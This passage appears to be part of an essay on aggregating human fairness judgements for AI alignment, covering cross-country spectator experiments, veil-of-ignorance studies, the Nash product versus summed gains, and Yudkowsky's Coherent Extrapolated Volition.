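y − f(y − m)²/(2X)

where m is the amount she thinks it fair for her to have and f is how much she cares about fairness. This is highest when y = m + X/f, so she keeps her fair share plus an extra amount that shrinks as f grows. If she has $10, thinks half is fair and gives Ben $2.80, she is keeping $2.20 too much by her own standard, and her f is about 4.5. If she divided the $10 between Ben and Cara instead, she would have nothing to gain and would give them $5 each. An AI that learned m instead of y could be fairer than anyone who taught it.

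### Spectators in 60 countries

Experimenters can measure m by using spectators, who divide money between other people and cannot keep any. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. Workers on an online labour market did a job, after which one worker in each pair had $6 and the other had nothing. Each spectator decided, for one real pair, whether to leave the money alone, change the division to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3.

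Some spectators heard that a lottery had decided who got the $6, and others that the more productive worker had earned it. A third group heard about a lottery but could redistribute the money only at a loss. To give the workers equal amounts, they had to take $4 from one and give the other only $2.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports the average results as Gini coefficients. For a pair, the coefficient is the difference between the two payments divided by their total, so it is 0 if both people get the same amount and 1 if one gets everything.

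| Why one worker had the $6 | Average Gini | Average share left to that worker |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | 0.366 | 68% |
| Luck, with a cost of redistributing | 0.417 | 71% |
| Merit | 0.678 | 84% |

(Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Across the World*, an early presentation of the study, put the effect of merit at 0.26 instead of 0.31. The effect of the cost was the same.)

The spectators left the lucky worker 68% of the money on average, which is close to the 72% that dictators in Engel's meta-analysis kept. The comparison is rough because Engel's dictators were mostly students, but it suggests that removing self-interest may not make the average division much more equal, because many people with nothing to gain think it right to let a winner keep all the money.

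The spectators cared surprisingly little about waste. An average Gini of 0.417 means that at least 58% of them redistributed something, even though half of what they took from the richer worker was lost. Redistribution therefore reduced the workers' total earnings, so a spectator who chose it must have valued a dollar for the poorer worker more than twice as much as a dollar for the richer one.

### Impartial people who disagree

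Countries differed most over luck. When a lottery decided the outcome, Norwegian spectators left the least inequality and Chinese spectators left the most. In both China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, a majority opposed redistributing gains from luck, according to AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?* Americans were near the middle in accepting inequality from luck, but among the four nations that most accepted inequality from merit. The distinction between luck and merit mattered most in Canada and Australia and least in India and China. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* describes a follow-up experiment in which adults decided how to reward two children for a task. Chinese adults accepted inequality from luck between five-year-olds almost as readily as between adults, while Norwegians hardly accepted it between children.

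Almås sorts people by the three views of fairness from Cappelen's investment experiment: egalitarians want equal shares, meritocrats reward performance but not luck, and libertarians accept the results of both performance and luck. An earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found similar shares of meritocrats in the United States and Norway, but more libertarians in the United States and more egalitarians in Norway.

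Each of these views is impartial, because its supporters would apply the same rule whichever worker won. Yet a libertarian AI would leave the unlucky worker with nothing, so an AI can be impartial without being kind. A developer who asks for ethical judgements also still has to choose between them or combine them, which raises the same questions about voting, averaging and whose answers to collect.

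Some disagreements about inequality are about facts. Almås and colleagues found that people around the world tend to attribute inequality more to luck than to merit, though opinions vary. Folkestad (2026), in *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?*, reports Cappelen and Tungodden's point that people who all want effort to count more than luck can still disagree about how much inequality to accept. Better information might settle such disputes. It would not have settled the disagreement among spectators in the experiment, who already knew why one worker had the money and what it would cost to share it.

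Views of fairness also depend on how people grew up. In an American trial that Almås cites, children randomly assigned to preschool became more egalitarian than a control group. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, people who had been more exposed to war divided money more equally with members of their own group, but not with outsiders. An AI that followed people's ethical judgements would reflect these experiences too.

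### Choosing without knowing one's place

Spectators are impartial because they have no stake in the outcome. The philosopher John Rawls proposed making people impartial in another way, by having them choose the rules of a society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will have in it. He thought they would protect the worst-off, whereas Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average.

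Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tried this with 2,508 people in five studies. In one version, players harvested trees, some in dense fields and others in sparse ones. Participants chose between an AI assistant that maximised the group's total harvest, mostly by working in the dense fields, and one that helped the worst-off players. Some participants knew which kind of field they had, and others chose before finding out.

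People behind the veil more often chose the assistant that helped the worst-off than people who knew their position did. Their attitudes to risk and their politics did not adequately explain the difference, and they were more likely to mention fairness as a reason. They were also more likely to stand by their choice after learning their position, even when changing it would have benefited them. This is encouraging for developers, because people may be more willing to accept an AI whose principle they would choose again.

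But the veil does not always lead people to the same principle. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) had 6,261 people consider specific dilemmas, such as which patient should get scarce medical care. Those who first imagined that they might be any of the people affected were more willing to save the greater number, and more likely to give a real donation to the more effective of two charities. Favoring the worst-off and favoring the greater number are both compatible with more impartial reasoning, but an AI following these preferences would act differently depending on which it followed when helping the worst-off person means helping fewer people.

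### Adding gains or multiplying them

The Nash product is a compromise between maximising the total and helping only the worst-off. It multiplies people's gains and picks the option with the largest result. Suppose one option gives Ann 9 units and Ben 2, and another gives them 5 each. The rule picks the second option because its product is larger, 25 against 18, even though its sum is smaller, 10 against 11. If anyone gains nothing, the product is zero, so the rule almost never picks an option that leaves a counted person with no gain.

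The product also avoids Adam and Eve's problem of not knowing whether her units were the same size as his. Multiplying all of Ben's numbers by ten makes the products 180 and 250, so the second option still wins, but the sums become 29 and 55, which reverses their order. However, the product depends on where zero is, so someone has to decide what counts as the starting point. If Ann and Ben already had 10 units each and the AI multiplied their totals instead of their gains, it would compare 19 × 12 = 228 with 15 × 15 = 225 and choose the unequal option.

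*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested which rule Americans prefer for choosing a compromise. Participants read about three groups of equal size and chose the "best compromise" from three health proposals. In one scenario, one proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cut it by $51 for everybody. Adding the groups' savings ranks the first proposal higher, while multiplying them ranks the second higher.

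In cases like this, where the two rules disagreed, 54% of the 216 answers participants gave without a visual aid matched the product and 17% matched the sum. A chart that showed each proposal's total as an area raised the product's share to 76% and lowered the sum's to 12%, although it should have favored the sum. People also preferred the product to Rawls's rule of helping whoever has least, and to a version of the sum with a penalty for inequality.

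The word "compromise" may have encouraged people to look for something every group could accept, and they might have answered differently if asked which proposal did the most good. Many also struggled with the numbers when they had no chart. Only 42% chose the proposal that both rules favoured, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. Moore and colleagues don't think people were multiplying in their heads, so the product may only approximate a simpler rule, such as avoiding any proposal that leaves a group with almost nothing.

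Neither rule accounts for how people got what they have. The spectators in 60 countries left almost twice as much inequality when it came from merit, even though the amounts of money were the same. To follow their judgements, an AI would need to know how each gain came about as well as its size.

Multiplying instead of adding would do little for outsiders. If everybody counted is equally well off, a small gain to an outsider gets the same relative weight as in the plain sum, and if everybody counted is selfish, it gets none. When the people counted are unequal, a product gives more weight to the concern for others of those who are worse off, so outsiders whose main supporters are rich would do worse than in a sum.

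### What people would want on reflection

CEV goes further than asking people to be impartial today, because the AI would try to predict what they would want after changing in ways they would approve of. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) describes four main changes: people would know more, think faster, be more the people they wished they were, and have grown up further together.

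Knowing more is the simplest of these changes. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box B would help him more. Thinking faster covers what he would work out with more time, including arguments he has not considered. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on a rival family but would give up that wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations.

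The third condition deals with desires that people would rather not have. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man and says it is to protect others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the wish to kill as part of what Fred really wants. The last condition means that the AI should also predict how people would influence one another, since nobody develops their values alone.

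These predictions will often be uncertain. Fred's wishes may depend on chance, contradict one another, or be so far from his present views that he couldn't understand them. Yudkowsky wants the AI to be less willing to act in each of these cases. He also wants it to need less agreement to prevent something than to steer people towards a particular future. If most people's distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody can follow now, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, though it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake that already exists.

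Where people still disagree, the AI weighs how many are on each side, how strongly they feel and how settled their views are. Opposition should block agreement more easily than support creates it. If the AI finds no agreement among people's wishes, it should shut down safely. Yudkowsky treats these rules as provisional because the AI first works out what kind of AI people would want, and may then replace itself with something else.

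Leaving disputed matters alone can favor one side. If people still disagreed about luck after reflection, an AI applying this rule to the worker with $6 and the worker with nothing would do nothing. The winner would keep the money, and the libertarians would get what they wanted even if they were a minority.

### Why reflection might make people kinder

Yudkowsky is hopeful mainly because people want to be better than they are. He also points out that many past cruelties, such as slavery, looked normal at the time, and suspects that some present practices, perhaps including keeping chimpanzees in cages, will later look just as bad. An AI that followed people's current preferences might preserve such practices, while one that followed CEV could anticipate that people would come to regret them.

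He also argues that kindness adds up across people, while hatred cancels out. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforce each other. Hatred cancels out only when its victims have enough influence to oppose it. A small minority may not have enough, as Cederborg argues about heretics, and pigs have none.

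Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be nice and the rest would allow cruelty to artificial people, as in Arbital's scenario. He thinks most people do want to be better, but calls his own intuition worthless as evidence. Even so, he would not add a bill of rights at the start, because he expects that at least three of any ten rights he wrote would be wrong. His safeguard is a "Last Judge", a person who may look at the predicted result and approve or stop it. If the judge stopped a cruel result, it would be because of the judge's values, not the aggregated preferences.

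He replies to critics who think people are too bad for CEV that they must be comparing humanity with some better standard, which also came from a human mind. This is a good reason to think people have the capacity for kindness. It doesn't show that most people would use it, since the standard may come from the critic's mind and not the majority's.

### What thinking and arguments do

Experiments can test whether a little more time to think makes people more generous. *Altruism, Fast and Slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2020) combined 22 studies with more than 12,000 people in which researchers pushed some participants to rely on intuition instead of deliberation. The average effect on generosity was close to zero. A few extra seconds or minutes of thought are a very weak version of the reflection Yudkowsky has in mind, so the result shows only that thinking does not reliably make people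 kinder by itself.

New arguments seem to have a larger effect. *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) randomly assigned discussion groups in large philosophy courses to study either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. The share of campus food purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among students who studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. This supports the claim that people would care more about animals if they knew more, because the students gave up something they liked for the sake of outsiders. But most of the meat-buying continued, and the students had heard mainly one side.

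In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements, even when they were asked to reflect first. If the order of arguments has a similar effect, two equally careful extrapolations of the same person could reach different conclusions. Yudkowsky's AI would treat this difference as uncertainty and hold back. That is safer than picking an order at random, but the AI could end up doing little on the questions where people most need guidance.

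Reflection can also strengthen partiality. Someone who wants to be a better person may want to be more loyal, and might become more devoted to their family, nation or religion at the expense of everyone else. Correcting factual mistakes doesn't necessarily remove a preference for one's own kind either. Caviola and colleagues found that the preference remained after they told people about animals' mental capacities.

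*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) raises the deeper problem that evolution shaped many human values, favouring whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. If people favour relatives and distrust strangers for that reason, the strength of these feelings is poor evidence that they are right. An AI that made human values more consistent might still preserve the bias. But evolution also shaped compassion and the ability to reason, so it is hard to know which values to reject on these grounds, and rejecting every value with an evolutionary history would leave none to give the AI.

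### Who is behind the veil

People can be impartial among those they are asked to consider without caring about anyone else. Both workers in the spectator experiment were human, and so was everyone whose place a participant behind the veil might take. A developer could include chickens too. With more than 20 billion chickens and about 8 billion people alive, participants would then have roughly a 70% chance of being a chicken and would probably want strict rules for farms. But the developer would have made the key decision by choosing whom to include.

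Removing people's selfish motives does not produce this wider concern either. The adults who would save one person before 100 pigs were not in either boat. The people who gave a compatriot more of an imaginary $1,000 than a foreigner also had no personal stake, and asking them to do what was morally right hardly changed their answers.

CEV leaves the matter to the people it counts, who could decide to give chimpanzees a say the next time the AI revises itself. According to Arbital, a small minority who care strongly about animals should be able to protect them, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet their needs in other ways. This is plausible for factory farming, but less so where hurting outsiders would still be useful. In those cases, the minority would be helped by Yudkowsky's rule that the AI needs less agreement to prevent something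 than to bring it about. But his rules also let strong opposition easily block a ban, which helps anyone who benefits from the harm.
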